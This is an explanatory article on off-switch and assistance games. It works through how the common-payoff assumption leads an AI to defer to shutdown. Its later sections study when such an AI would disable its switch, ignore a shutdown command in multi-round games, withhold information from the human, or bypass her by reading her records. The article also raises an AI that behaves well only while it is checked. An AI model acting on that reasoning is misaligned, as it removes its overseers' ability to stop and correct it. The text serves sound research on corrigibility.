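# The common-payoff assumption in models of AI shutdown and oversight

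## How does the off-switch game work?

In models of AI oversight and shutdown, the common-payoff assumption is that every outcome is worth exactly as much to the AI as to the human it serves. The best-known models are games in the economist's sense, with two players, a few moves each, and a number assigned to each possible ending. Researchers use them to work out when a competent AI pursuing its objective would leave a person free to stop it.

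Shutdown gets in the way of almost any objective. A robot told to fetch the coffee cannot fetch it once someone has turned it off, so it has a reason to keep its off switch out of reach, even if nobody programmed it with a survival instinct. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and one of the inventors of the off-switch game, calls this the off-switch problem in *Human Compatible* (2019) and puts it at the core of controlling intelligent systems.

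Researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Nate Soares and colleagues popularized the term. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced their work in *New paper* (2014), which defines a corrigible system more fully as one that “cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention”, even though rational agents have default incentives to resist. Soares and colleagues looked for an objective that would make an AI shut down when a button is pressed, without giving it a reason to block the button or get someone to press it. They found none that met all their requirements. The off-switch game adds no reward for obedience. It was designed to examine whether an AI that is merely unsure what the human wants would leave the switch alone.

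### Payoffs and private information

A payoff is the number that a player in a game tries to maximize. It covers everything the player cares about in an outcome, not just money. A player who is uncertain how moves will turn out compares them by expected payoff, which is found by multiplying each possible payoff by its probability and adding the results. A move with a 60% chance of +30 and a 40% chance of −20 has an expected payoff of 18 − 8 = 10. Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, traces the idea from Arnauld in 1662 through Bernoulli, who replaced money with utility in 1738, to the axioms that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in 1944. AI adopted this notion of rational choice when it became a field.

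A player's best move in a game may depend on what the other player will do, and often on something only the other player knows. Game theorists model such private information as a chance move at the start of the game, which draws the unknown quantity from a probability distribution called the prior. Both players know the prior, but only one sees the result of the draw. The other must rely on the prior and on what the informed player's behaviour reveals.

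*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the relation between a human and a helpful robot as a common-payoff game. Inverse reinforcement learning is an older technique for inferring what someone values from their behavior. In the cooperative version, both players act and receive the same payoff at every step, but only the human observes the parameter that determines the payoff. The optimal policy pair is the pair of plans with the highest expected common payoff. Under such a pair, the human may well teach and the robot learn, because a better-informed robot increases the payoff for both, even though neither is rewarded for teaching or learning itself. Russell now calls these games assistance games, and later work has extended them to cases in which neither player sees the whole situation.

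His paperclip game is a small example of the mechanism. Harriet, the human, can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. Robbie, the robot, watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose Harriet values a paperclip at 45 cents and a staple at 55, which Robbie does not know. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth $1.10. In the game's only equilibrium (a set of plans from which no player gains by changing its own plan alone), she makes one of each, worth $1.00. Robbie then makes 50 of each, worth $50.00 to her, whereas two staples would have led Robbie to make 90 more, worth $49.50 (own calculation). The extra fifty cents from Robbie's output outweighs the ten cents she loses on her own.

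### The rules

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) applied this scheme to shutdown. The AI is considering a single action, whose value to the human is U_H. The AI moves first and has three options. It can bypass the human by acting without giving her a chance to stop the action, for example by disabling the off switch. It can defer to her by proposing the action and waiting for her to either allow it or switch the AI off. Or it can switch itself off. Switching the AI off is worth 0, whoever does it.

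| The AI's move | The human allows the action | The human vetoes it |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass | U_H | U_H |
| Defer | U_H | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The human's choice matters only in the middle row. Each cell holds one number because the human and the AI receive the same payoff. (The next section covers the reasons for this assumption.) Both players know the rules, but the human knows U_H exactly, while the AI knows only the prior from which it was drawn.

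The table also assumes that the action is worth the same with or without permission, so asking doesn't lower the payoff. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lists free human feedback among the conditions that the main results need. It attributes those results to the common payoff combined with the AI's uncertainty about it.

The off-switch game has one action, one human and one round, so it is much simpler than any real system. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare it to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a deliberately simple model used to represent many more complicated situations. They expect its main lesson, that an AI should be uncertain how good its own actions are, to hold when others extend the model to include more people, more machines or more time.

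### An action worth between −40 and +60

In Russell's numerical example, Robbie is Harriet's personal assistant and could book her into an expensive hotel. It does not know how she will weigh the room against the price, and it considers every value of U_H between −40 and +60 equally likely.

If Robbie books at once, the expected payoff is the midpoint of the range, +10. If it switches itself off, the payoff is 0. If it defers, Harriet allows the booking whenever U_H is positive. The positive part of the range, from 0 to 60, makes up 60 of the 100 units, so she says yes with probability 0.6, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. She says no with probability 0.4, and both players get 0. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18.

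If Robbie couldn't ask, it would book, since booking is worth 10 on average and not booking is worth 0, and it would run a 40% risk of leaving Harriet worse off. Robbie asks when it can, which adds 8 points on average. The whole gain comes from the 40% of cases in which booking would leave Harriet worse off, by an average of 20 points, because her veto reduces that loss to zero (0.4 × 20 = 8, own calculation).

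Russell also mentions the mirror image, a range from −60 to +40. Its average is −10, so a Robbie that could not ask would switch itself off. Deferring is then worth 0.4 × 20 = 8 (own calculation), and this time the gain comes from good bookings that Robbie would otherwise not have made.

### Why deferring is never worse

The incentive to defer, Δ, is the expected payoff from deferring minus the expected payoff of the better alternative. Write π(U_H) for the probability that the human allows an action worth U_H to her, and E for the expected value. Then

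Δ = E[π(U_H) · U_H] − max{E[U_H], 0}.

The first term is the AI's payoff from deferring to the human, since it gets U_H when she allows the action and 0 when she vetoes it. The second is the larger of its payoffs from bypassing her and switching itself off. A rational human allows the action exactly when U_H is at least 0, so her π is 1 then and 0 otherwise.

Theorem 1 in *The Off-Switch Game* shows that if the human is rational, then Δ ≥ 0, which means that deferring is never worse than the best alternative. If the human is rational and the AI assigns nonzero probability to both positive and negative values of U_H, then Δ > 0, and deferring is the AI's only best move.

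The proof needs nothing beyond the payoff table. Fix any value of U_H. Bypassing yields U_H and switching off yields 0. Deferring to a rational human yields whichever of the two is larger, max{U_H, 0}, because she picks the larger. So deferring does at least as well as either alternative at every value of U_H, and it must do at least as well on average:

E[max{U_H, 0}] ≥ max{E[U_H], 0}.

That is the first part. For the second, note where deferring does strictly better. It beats bypassing whenever U_H is negative, by the size of the loss avoided, and it beats switching off whenever U_H is positive, by the size of the gain kept. If both signs have positive probability, deferring has a strictly higher average than each alternative. The smaller of the two margins is the incentive:

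Δ = min{E[−U_H | U_H < 0] · Pr(U_H < 0), E[U_H | U_H > 0] · Pr(U_H > 0)}.

For the hotel, this gives the smaller of 0.4 × 20 = 8 and 0.6 × 30 = 18. The result is 8, which equals 18 − 10.

The proof uses the common-payoff assumption early, when the human picks the larger number. She picks the one that is larger for her, and it is larger for the AI too only because they share the payoff. The two plans, "defer" and "allow if U_H is at least 0", form an optimal policy pair because no plan can yield more than max{U_H, 0} from any given action.

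This result doesn't depend on the shape of the prior, and the AI need not be in serious doubt. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives an example in which Robbie is 90% sure Harriet will like the hotel, with U_H uniform between −10 and +90. Booking at once is worth 40 and deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so deferring is still strictly better, but only by half a point. For ranges 100 units wide with a positive average, the incentive to defer equals the square of the worst possible loss divided by 200 (own calculation). Cutting the worst loss from 40, as in Russell's example, to 10 therefore cuts the incentive from 8 to 0.5. A small deduction for Harriet's time would cancel the incentive in Neth's example but leave most of it in Russell's.

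Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same pattern when the AI's belief follows a bell curve. The incentive to ask grows as the curve widens, shrinks as its average moves away from zero in either direction, and vanishes when the AI becomes certain. An AI that knows that U_H is +10 and that the human is rational gets 10 whether it asks or not, so it has no reason to prefer either option.

In a variant of the game, the AI receives a noisy reading of what the human wants, and the designer can make it trust that reading less than it should. The average payoff is highest when the AI is exactly as uncertain as the evidence warrants. Any more uncertainty strengthens its incentive to defer but makes it less useful, so designers should not make an AI as uncertain as they can.

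### Deferring as a way of learning

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues liken their argument to a classic result about evidence. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who maximises expected payoff, and who is certain to update on evidence by the rules of probability, never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing. Neth sets out the inequality. Let the evidence divide the possibilities into cells C, each with probability p(C), and let f range over the available options:

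Σ p(C) · max E[f | C] ≥ max E[f].

On the left, the chooser learns which cell is the true one before picking the best option for it, while on the right the chooser picks now. In the hotel example, the two cells are "Harriet likes it" and "Harriet does not". If Robbie could find out which is true and then decide for itself, it would book in the first case and do nothing in the second. Its expected payoff would be 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18, compared with 10 for deciding at once. The information is therefore worth 8, which equals the incentive to defer.

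The two figures agree because Robbie, once informed, would make the same choice as Harriet. Neth points out that deferring still differs from learning. An AI that defers gives up the option of hearing "no" and booking anyway, which an AI that only learns Harriet's verdict keeps. That option is worthless in the basic game but has value once her verdict can be wrong, a case covered in a later section.

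The comparison with evidence also explains why uncertainty alone does not produce deference. An agent that can learn nothing more about its payoff can replace the distribution with its average without losing anything. A Robbie that is unsure between −40 and +60, with nobody to ask, behaves just like one that is certain of +10. The human's decision changes this because it gives Robbie information about U_H.

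### A switch pressed at random

Suppose instead that Harriet's decision does not depend on what the booking is worth to her. She allows it with probability p, say by tossing a weighted coin. Deferring is then worth p × 10, which cannot exceed the 10 that Robbie gets by booking at once. If p is 0.6, the rate at which the rational Harriet said yes, deferring is worth 6 instead of 18 (own calculation), and Robbie should bypass her.

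The same holds for any prior. If the human presses the switch at random, deferring is worth p · E[U_H], which always lies between 0 and E[U_H]. The AI can get the larger of those two values by switching itself off or acting without deferring. Deferring can at best tie, for instance when p is 1 and the human never presses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a random press to a lightning strike. An AI that shares the human's goals has good reason to protect itself from lightning, which is as likely to stop a good plan as a bad one.

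The formula for Δ shows exactly how much the difference is worth. The expected payoff from deferring splits into two parts:

E[π(U_H) · U_H] = E[π(U_H)] · E[U_H] + Cov(π(U_H), U_H).

The last term, the covariance, measures how far approval and value rise together. The rational Harriet and the coin-tossing Harriet both approve 60% of the time, so the first part is 0.6 × 10 = 6 for each. The covariance is 12 for the rational Harriet and 0 for the coin-tossing one, so Δ is +8 with the rational Harriet and −4 with the coin-tossing one (own calculation). If Harriet approved just as often but tended to veto the better hotels, the covariance would be negative, and Robbie would do worse by deferring to her than to the coin.

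## Why do the models give the human and the AI the same payoff?

Assistance games, including the off-switch game, require only that the human and the AI have the same payoff. The AI doesn't have to know what that payoff is, and the two players don't have to have the same information about the world. In the hotel example, a booking is worth exactly as much to Robbie as to Harriet, although Robbie doesn't know how much that is.

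### What the players share

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the human and the robot share a single payoff function, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write as R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). Its inputs are the state of the world, the human's action, the robot's action and θ, a parameter that only the human sees. In the off-switch game, θ is U_H.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that even an AI that knew the payoff function perfectly might need an off switch, because it might lack some key fact and choose a course of action that the human knows to be disastrous. For example, Robbie could know exactly how Harriet weighs comfort against price and still book a room in the wrong city because nobody has told it that her conference has moved.

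A shared payoff also doesn't mean that the AI has the human's desires. Its designers want it to have one fixed objective, which is to get the human what she values, and to get better at this as it learns her values. Hadfield-Menell gave an example on AXRP (2021), a podcast about research on AI risk. A robot that learned a person's morning routine and naively adopted the person's goals would wash its own face and try to drink coffee. A helpful robot would make the coffee while the person was washing.

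Researchers still build on this assumption. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an assistant that interacts with a human over many rounds and sees her actions but not her preferences. Both receive the same reward in each round. The researchers measure the players' performance by "assistance regret", the gap between what the two earned together and what the best pair of plans, chosen in hindsight, would have earned. A single score can cover both players because they share a payoff. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) has the same structure, with a block-building task in which only the human knows which Tetris shape she wants.

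### A design specification

The simplest reason is that an AI is a product. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that the robot's goal is "by design" to optimize utility for the human, so the common payoff in their model is part of the robot's specification, not a prediction about how machines will turn out.

Economists, by contrast, usually assume that the two parties have different interests. In a principal–agent model, a principal (such as a company) wants an agent (such as an employee) to act in its interest. The employee has her own interests and often knows things the company does not, so the company must use wages or other incentives to get her to do what it wants. In his 1975 article "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B", the management scholar Steven Kerr described many ways such incentives go wrong.

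Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that an artificial agent has no prior desires that its designers must overcome with incentives. On this view, misalignment arises only because designers can't state the correct reward function. If they could, they could program it in. For instance, if designers reward a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt, its best plan is to dump the same dirt and clean it up again and again. The off-switch paper likens the problem to incomplete contracts in economics, where no contract can provide for every situation. With a common payoff, designers don't have to provide for every situation, because they make the human's actual payoff the AI's objective and leave the AI to work out the details.

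The same idea separates assistance games from reward learning, the approach behind reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reward learning, developers first use people's judgments to fit a reward function and then train the AI to maximize it. Shah and colleagues argued in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) that assistance is better. In Garber and colleagues' summary of the argument, an assistance game combines learning the reward and choosing actions in a single policy, which leaves room for teaching and active learning.

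The hotel example shows why this matters for shutdown. Suppose Robbie's developers fit a reward function to Harriet's past choices, and it gives the booking a value of +10. If Robbie maximizes this function, it will book without asking Harriet, because it treats the booking's value as already known. In an assistance game, +10 is the average of Robbie's beliefs about Harriet's payoff, which could be anywhere from −40 to +60, so Robbie asks her. An AI that treats an estimate of the human's payoff as its objective in effect has its own payoff, which can differ from the human's.

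### Isolating the effect of uncertainty

A common payoff also lets researchers study uncertainty by itself. A Robbie that is certain the booking is worth +10 to Harriet gains nothing by deferring to her if she is rational, while the unsure Robbie in Russell's example gains 8. The payoffs, the rules and the average are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the uncertainty. If Robbie also earned a commission on each booking, a decision to bypass Harriet could reflect either its beliefs or the commission, and the comparison would tell researchers much less about uncertainty.

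Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) conclude that a cooperative agent defers because it is uncertain about the other's preferences and assumes that the other is good at acting on them. The word "cooperative" implies the common-payoff assumption, which Garber and colleagues (AAAI 2025) state explicitly when they explain where the 2017 result comes from. Uncertainty alone would not be enough to make the AI defer, because an AI that didn't care about Harriet's payoff would have no reason to find out what it was.

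### Simpler mathematics

When the human and the AI have the same payoff, each pair of plans has a single expected value, and the best pair is one with the highest value. At least one such pair exists if the number of possible plans is finite. When the payoffs differ, the pair that is best for one player may be bad for the other, so the modeller has to decide whose payoff counts or look for an equilibrium instead.

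An optimal policy pair is always an equilibrium. If either player could gain by changing its own plan, the common payoff would rise, and the original pair would not have been optimal. Neither player needs to randomize. Garber and colleagues prove this by replacing random plans with fixed ones, one player at a time. Whatever a player observes, its expected payoff from a random choice is an average over the possible moves, and an average can't exceed its largest component. The player can therefore switch to the best of those moves without lowering the common payoff, and the other player can then do the same. For example, if Robbie tossed a fair coin between booking and deferring, it would expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 18 = 14, less than the 18 it gets by always deferring (own calculation). Randomizing does help in rock-paper-scissors, where the players have opposing payoffs and an opponent can exploit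 a player who always chooses rock.

Not every equilibrium is optimal, however. Suppose Harriet plans to veto whatever Robbie proposes. Robbie then does best to book without asking, which is worth 10, while deferring would be worth 0. Since Robbie never asks, Harriet gains nothing by changing her plan. They are in equilibrium at 10, although they could have had 18 (own calculation). A rational Harriet would not follow this plan if Robbie did ask, but the example shows that players with a common payoff can still fail to coordinate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same reservation about their own results, since an optimal pair is the best that the human and the robot can do if they coordinate perfectly beforehand, and a robot in the real world can't count on that.

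The assumption also makes optimal plans easier to compute. In general, finding the best plans for two cooperating players who see different things is extremely hard. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the human's only private information is θ, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the problem then reduces to planning for one imaginary coordinator. This coordinator sees what both players see and gives each a rule for turning private information into actions. It must consider one hidden situation for each combination of a world state and a value of θ. It can plan for both players because they share one payoff. Even with a shared payoff, Garber and colleagues prove that in a version of the off-switch game where neither player sees everything, finding an optimal pair of plans is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly.

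Finally, neither player can profit at the other's expense, which removes the usual motive for deception. If Robbie made the hotel look cheaper than it was, Harriet might approve a booking worth −20 to her, and Robbie would lose the same 20 points. *AssistanceZero* (2025), a paper on training AI assistants in Minecraft, lists this as one of the advantages of assistance games over RLHF. The shared payoff also gives the human a reason to be informative. Hadfield-Menell pointed out on AXRP that people do change their behavior when they know someone is watching and learning from it.

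The argument can fail when the human uses information poorly. Garber and colleagues consider a human who ignores what she could infer about the situation from the AI's decision to ask her. Giving her more information can then lower the common payoff, so an AI that shares her payoff could have a reason to keep her less informed. Even though the AI would be withholding information for her benefit, this would still be a problem for anyone relying on her oversight.

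### Other ways to relate the payoffs

Common-payoff games are one of several classes that game theorists distinguish by how the players' payoffs are related.

| Class of game | How the payoffs are related | What follows | Hotel example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-payoff | Every outcome gives both players the same payoff | With finitely many plans, a best pair exists and is an equilibrium | Robbie's payoff is Harriet's payoff |
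| Potential | Each player's gain from changing its own plan equals the change in one shared function | With finitely many plans, the pair that maximizes the shared function is an equilibrium, but may not be best for either player | Harriet also gets 5 points whenever Robbie asks |
| General | No particular relation | Finite games have an equilibrium, but it may need random moves | Robbie earns a commission that Harriet doesn't share |
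| Zero-sum | One player's gain is the other's loss | The players have nothing to gain by cooperating | Robbie's payoff is the negative of Harriet's |

Every common-payoff game is also a potential game, with the common payoff as the shared function. A game can remain a potential game even when the players' payoffs differ. For example, Harriet gets 5 extra points when Robbie asks her, because she likes being asked. Only Robbie decides whether to ask, so the bonus doesn't affect her choices. Robbie doesn't receive it, so it doesn't affect Robbie's choices either. Each still acts as if maximizing the original payoff (own calculation). A later section covers what researchers have proved about potential games.

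In the zero-sum case, the theorem from the previous section is reversed, and Robbie can never do better by deferring than by booking or switching itself off. Deferring to a rational Harriet gives her the larger of U_H and 0, so Robbie, whose payoff is the opposite of hers, gets the smaller of −U_H and 0. With Russell's numbers, Robbie would expect −18 from deferring, −10 from booking and 0 from switching itself off (own calculation). Harriet's veto protected both players in the original game, but here she blocks the bookings that would benefit Robbie and allows only those that hurt it.

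### What the modelled payoff leaves out

Even a perfectly shared payoff may not include everything the human cares about. Garber and colleagues suggest reading the payoff in their model as the function that best describes what the human acts to maximize. This function may not represent her full preferences, because the usual ways of writing payoffs can't express some complex ones. Maximizing it can therefore leave her worse off overall, and they conclude that an AI that avoids shutdown in order to maximize it may still be cause for concern.

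The payoff table for the off-switch game, for example, gives a booking the same value with or without Harriet's permission, so it leaves out any harm to her from losing the decision, if she minds that. A modeller could add a term for this or any other omission, but only after thinking of it. A proof that an AI acts optimally for the payoff in the table is therefore weaker than a proof that it does what Harriet would want.

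### Does the assumption presuppose a solved problem?

Critics can object that giving the AI the human's payoff assumes that a large part of alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, has already been solved. People want an off switch largely in case alignment has failed, and the theorem does not apply if it has.

Current training methods strengthen the objection, because they give developers less control over the result than "by design" implies. Developers of large neural networks don't write an objective into the finished system. They adjust the network until its behavior scores well on training examples. Many different programs could produce the same behavior on those examples, and only some would keep track of their uncertainty about what people want and let people correct them.

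Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, object to the arrangement itself as one-sided, because the AI must serve human goals while humans take no account of the AI's. They argue that a highly capable AI that got nothing in return would lack a robust reason to keep cooperating. They add that the approach assumes the AI has a motivation that is "neither theoretically justified nor practically verifiable".

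Their argument about reciprocity applies to an AI that has goals of its own to trade, and Robbie has none in the common-payoff model. A hotel worth +30 to Harriet is already worth +30 to Robbie, so a further reward for helping her would serve no purpose. The point about verification is harder to answer. The off-switch game includes no method for checking whether a particular system has the payoff assumed in the model, and an AI with another payoff might behave just as well while someone was checking.

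The standard reply is that the theorem states what a rational AI would do if it shared the human's payoff and was unsure what that payoff was, which holds whether or not anyone builds such an AI. Hadfield-Menell said on AXRP that assistance games are primarily an analytical tool. They can suggest what a safe interaction with advanced AI would look like and give researchers targets, but not a recipe. He didn't claim that designing existing systems as solutions to assistance games would meaningfully reduce existential risk. He thought the methods available in 2021 could not track uncertainty about human goals well enough for systems powerful enough to be dangerous.

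The objection is right that the theorem offers no reassurance about a real AI without separate evidence that the AI's payoff matches the human's. But the objection goes too far if it treats alignment as a single problem that the model assumes solved. Making an AI care about the human's payoff is a different task from finding out what that payoff is in every situation, and the model assumes only that the first is done. The theorem shows that an AI can be safe to switch off before the second is complete, provided that the AI judges its own uncertainty accurately and the human chooses well.

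Sharing an uncertain payoff with the human gives the AI a positive reason to leave its off switch alone, which was an advance on earlier work. Soares and colleagues had tried to add shutdown to a given objective, but according to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best they achieved was an AI indifferent between disabling its switch and turning itself off.

The assumption also helps find problems that better values would not fix. If an AI that shares the human's payoff exactly would still bypass her, the cause can't be a conflict of goals. Garber and colleagues make this assumption in their model and still find cases in which the best plan for both players has the AI act without asking. They expect the assumption to fail sometimes in practice and suggest relaxing it in future work.

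## When does an AI that shares the human's payoff still refuse to defer?

A common payoff alone doesn't guarantee that an AI will defer. The basic off-switch game also assumes that the human never makes a mistake, that asking her doesn't lower the payoff, that she has all the information the AI has, and that the AI has no other way to learn what she wants. If one of these conditions fails, an AI with the same payoff as the human may do best by bypassing her. In every hotel example below, Robbie and Harriet still have the same payoff.

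### When the human makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows quite well what it should do, and the toddler can't judge its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

Adults make mistakes too. Suppose Harriet gives Robbie the wrong answer with probability e, whatever the hotel is worth to her. She then approves a good hotel with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth

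0.6 × (1 − e) × 30 − 0.4 × e × 20 = 18 − 26e.

Booking without asking is still worth 10, so Robbie defers if the error rate e is below 8/26, or about 0.31, and bypasses her if it is higher (own calculation). An error rate of 10% lowers the value of deferring from 18 to 15.4, still well above 10.

A more confident AI stops deferring at a much lower rate of human error. In Neth's example, where Robbie is 90% sure that Harriet will like the hotel, he stops deferring once she gives the wrong answer more than about 1.2% of the time. Neth points out that such errors can have ordinary causes, such as Robbie mishearing Harriet, or Harriet lying or deceiving herself about what she wants. An AI that is certain of U_H won't defer if any human error could affect the outcome. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that such an AI has a reason to bypass the human or switch itself off unless she is perfectly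 rational.

People are less likely to get a decision wrong when a lot depends on it. To capture this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a "noisily rational" human, who approves an action with probability

π(U_H) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U_H/β)).

The parameter β measures how unreliable Harriet is. She becomes perfectly rational as β approaches 0 and closer to choosing at random as it grows without limit. With β = 10, she approves a hotel worth +30 about 95% of the time and one worth +5 about 62% of the time. She gets about 14% of decisions wrong, but mostly when little is at stake, so deferring to her is still worth about 16.5. If she made mistakes at the same overall rate regardless of the stakes, it would be worth about 14.4. Robbie stops deferring to the noisily rational Harriet only when β exceeds about 43, where she gets more than a third of her decisions wrong (own calculation).

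For an AI whose belief about U_H follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the incentive to defer:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U_H)] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π′ is the rate at which the human's probability of approval rises with the action's value, and C is the event that she overrules the AI's best guess. The second term is the expected loss from her interventions if she made them at random. The first is the gain from her interventions depending on the action's value, and it is large when the AI is very uncertain and she responds strongly to that value. If μ is 0, the AI has no best guess for her to overrule, and it defers to any noisily rational human, however unreliable.

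Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, object that this analysis is not fully game-theoretic, because players in game theory are supposed to be rational. They replace the erring human with a rational one who maximizes her real payoff with some probability and its negative otherwise. Since she has only two options, picking the worse one is the same as picking the better one for the opposite payoff, so she behaves just as the erring human did.

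This lets them drop the bell curve and the particular formula for human error. The AI needs only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value when good, its average value when bad, and the human's reliability in each of the two cases. Deferring is then worth the gains from good actions that she correctly approves, minus the losses from bad actions that she wrongly approves. (The theorem as printed uses the probability that she is right about a bad action in the loss term, but the proof correctly uses the probability that she is wrong.)

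Suppose Harriet wrongly vetoes good hotels at rate v and wrongly approves bad ones at rate a. Deferring to her is then worth 18 − 18v − 8a, while booking at once is worth 10. If her only errors are wrongful vetoes, Robbie does better by not deferring once v exceeds about 0.44. If her only errors are wrongful approvals, deferring is never worse than booking at once, because it is still worth 10 even when she approves everything (own calculation). An AI that expects its action to be good therefore has a reason to bypass someone who says no too often, but not someone who approves whatever it proposes.

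In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a related assistance game in which the human gives orders and the robot learns about the payoff from them, deciding each time whether to obey. They prove that the best robot obeys every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational. When they simulated a noisily rational human choosing among ten actions, the robot became less obedient as it learned her preferences, until it followed an order only when the ordered action was the best one available. Less rational humans eventually gained more from a disobedient robot, but the gain took longer to appear because their orders were weaker evidence of what they wanted.

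Milli and colleagues recommend that designers err on the side of obedience, partly through the choice of learning method. The result favoring disobedience assumes that the robot has an accurate model of the person, and they think any real model of human preferences will almost certainly contain errors. A robot that acts on whichever preferences best explain the human's orders will follow her first order whenever any other robot that infers preferences from orders would. A robot that averages over all the preferences she might have is best in theory, but it may disobey that first order.

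### When asking costs something

Asking takes up Harriet's time, and because she and Robbie share a payoff, the loss counts equally for Robbie. If asking lowers the payoff by c points, deferring is worth 18 − c, so Robbie stops asking when c exceeds 8. If Harriet also makes mistakes at rate e, Robbie defers only while 26e + c is less than 8, so an error rate of 10% lowers the highest acceptable c from 8 to 5.4 (own calculation).

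When the stakes are lower, asking brings less benefit but is often just as burdensome. Suppose Robbie is also choosing a breakfast for Harriet, worth anything from −4 to +6 to her. Asking first would raise the expected payoff by only 0.8 points, so if each question subtracts 1 point, Robbie should ask about the hotel but order the breakfast without asking (own calculation). Most people would want an assistant to work this way. But it is risky, because the AI decides which matters are too small to ask about and can get this wrong.

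*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses an assistance game to decide when a conversational assistant should ask its user to clarify a request. The payoff in this game can vary continuously with the assistant's actions, so maximizing the user's payoff is a different task from identifying exactly what she intended.

### When the game continues after a veto

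In the one-round game, switching Robbie off prevents only the action it proposed. In a longer game, it also prevents Robbie from being useful later. Garber and colleagues note that earlier work has found new incentives to avoid shutdown in games with several rounds.

Suppose Robbie proposes two hotels to Harriet, one after the other, for separate trips. Each could be worth anything from −40 to +60. If Harriet switches Robbie off after the first proposal, she loses the second, which is worth 18 on average. She will therefore accept a first hotel as bad as −18 to keep Robbie running, and their expected shared payoff is about 30.4. Now suppose Robbie treats the off switch as a refusal of the first hotel only, so it stays on and proposes the second. If Harriet knows it will do this, their expected shared payoff is 36 (own calculation). An AI that shares her payoff therefore has a reason to ignore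 a shutdown command.

A simple fix is to give Harriet a third answer, "not this one". She can then reject a hotel without losing Robbie's help, and Robbie gains nothing by staying on when she does switch it off. But longer plans bring back the problems of human error and the burden of asking. A plan with many steps is harder to judge than a single booking, and if Robbie breaks it into smaller, easier questions, it has to ask far more of them.

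### When the AI can learn elsewhere

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues name another limit of their model: the AI can learn about the payoff only from the human's decision. An AI with another source of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide whether to act.

For example, suppose Robbie can read Harriet's travel diary, which shows whether she would like the hotel. Reading the diary and then deciding alone is worth 18, the same as asking Harriet if she never makes mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, asking her is worth only 15.4, so Robbie does better by reading the diary and deciding alone (own calculation). *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference is "hostage to the information architecture", as well as to how accurately the AI judges its own uncertainty. The result can therefore easily fail for AI systems that can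 read a person's messages and records, since they may have many ways to learn what she wants without giving her a chance to stop them.

### When the AI knows something the human doesn't

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the AI knows. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption in the Partially Observable Off-Switch Game. Each player sees only part of the situation, but they still share a payoff, the human is rational, and asking the human does not itself lower the payoff.

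Their main example is the File Deletion Game. A human wants an AI to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has either legacy code written for version 1.0 or modern code written for version 2.0, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Both players get 0 if the AI doesn't run the code, and the following payoffs if it does.

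| The human sees | The AI sees legacy code | The AI sees modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

The −5 is a crash. Legacy code on version 2.0 merely fails to delete the files, so it costs only 1.

If the AI always defers, the human learns nothing about the code from being asked. If she has version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she vetoes it. If she has version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = +2, so she allows it. Each version is equally likely, so the expected payoff is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.

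The players can do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and defers only when it sees modern code. Running legacy code has an average payoff of (3 − 1)/2 = 1. When the code is modern, the human vetoes it on version 1.0 and allows it on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5. The expected payoff is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 7/4. Garber and colleagues show that this is the only optimal policy pair, so under the best plan for the human, the AI acts without asking her half the time.

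If the AI always asked, the human would veto legacy code on version 1.0, where it works, because she couldn't rule out a crash. Running legacy code without asking gains the +3 payoff on version 1.0 and adds no new losses, because she would have allowed it on version 2.0 anyway. It also makes the AI's questions more informative, since she knows it asks only about modern code. Garber and colleagues describe this as implicit communication, in which deferring gives the human one bit of information about what the AI has seen.

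Always deferring is optimal if the AI's observations add nothing to what the human already knows, as in the original off-switch game, and never deferring is optimal if the human's observations add nothing to what the AI knows. Between these extremes, giving the human more information does not always make the AI defer more.

Garber and colleagues disprove this with a variant of the game that has three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code, A and B.

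| Version | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

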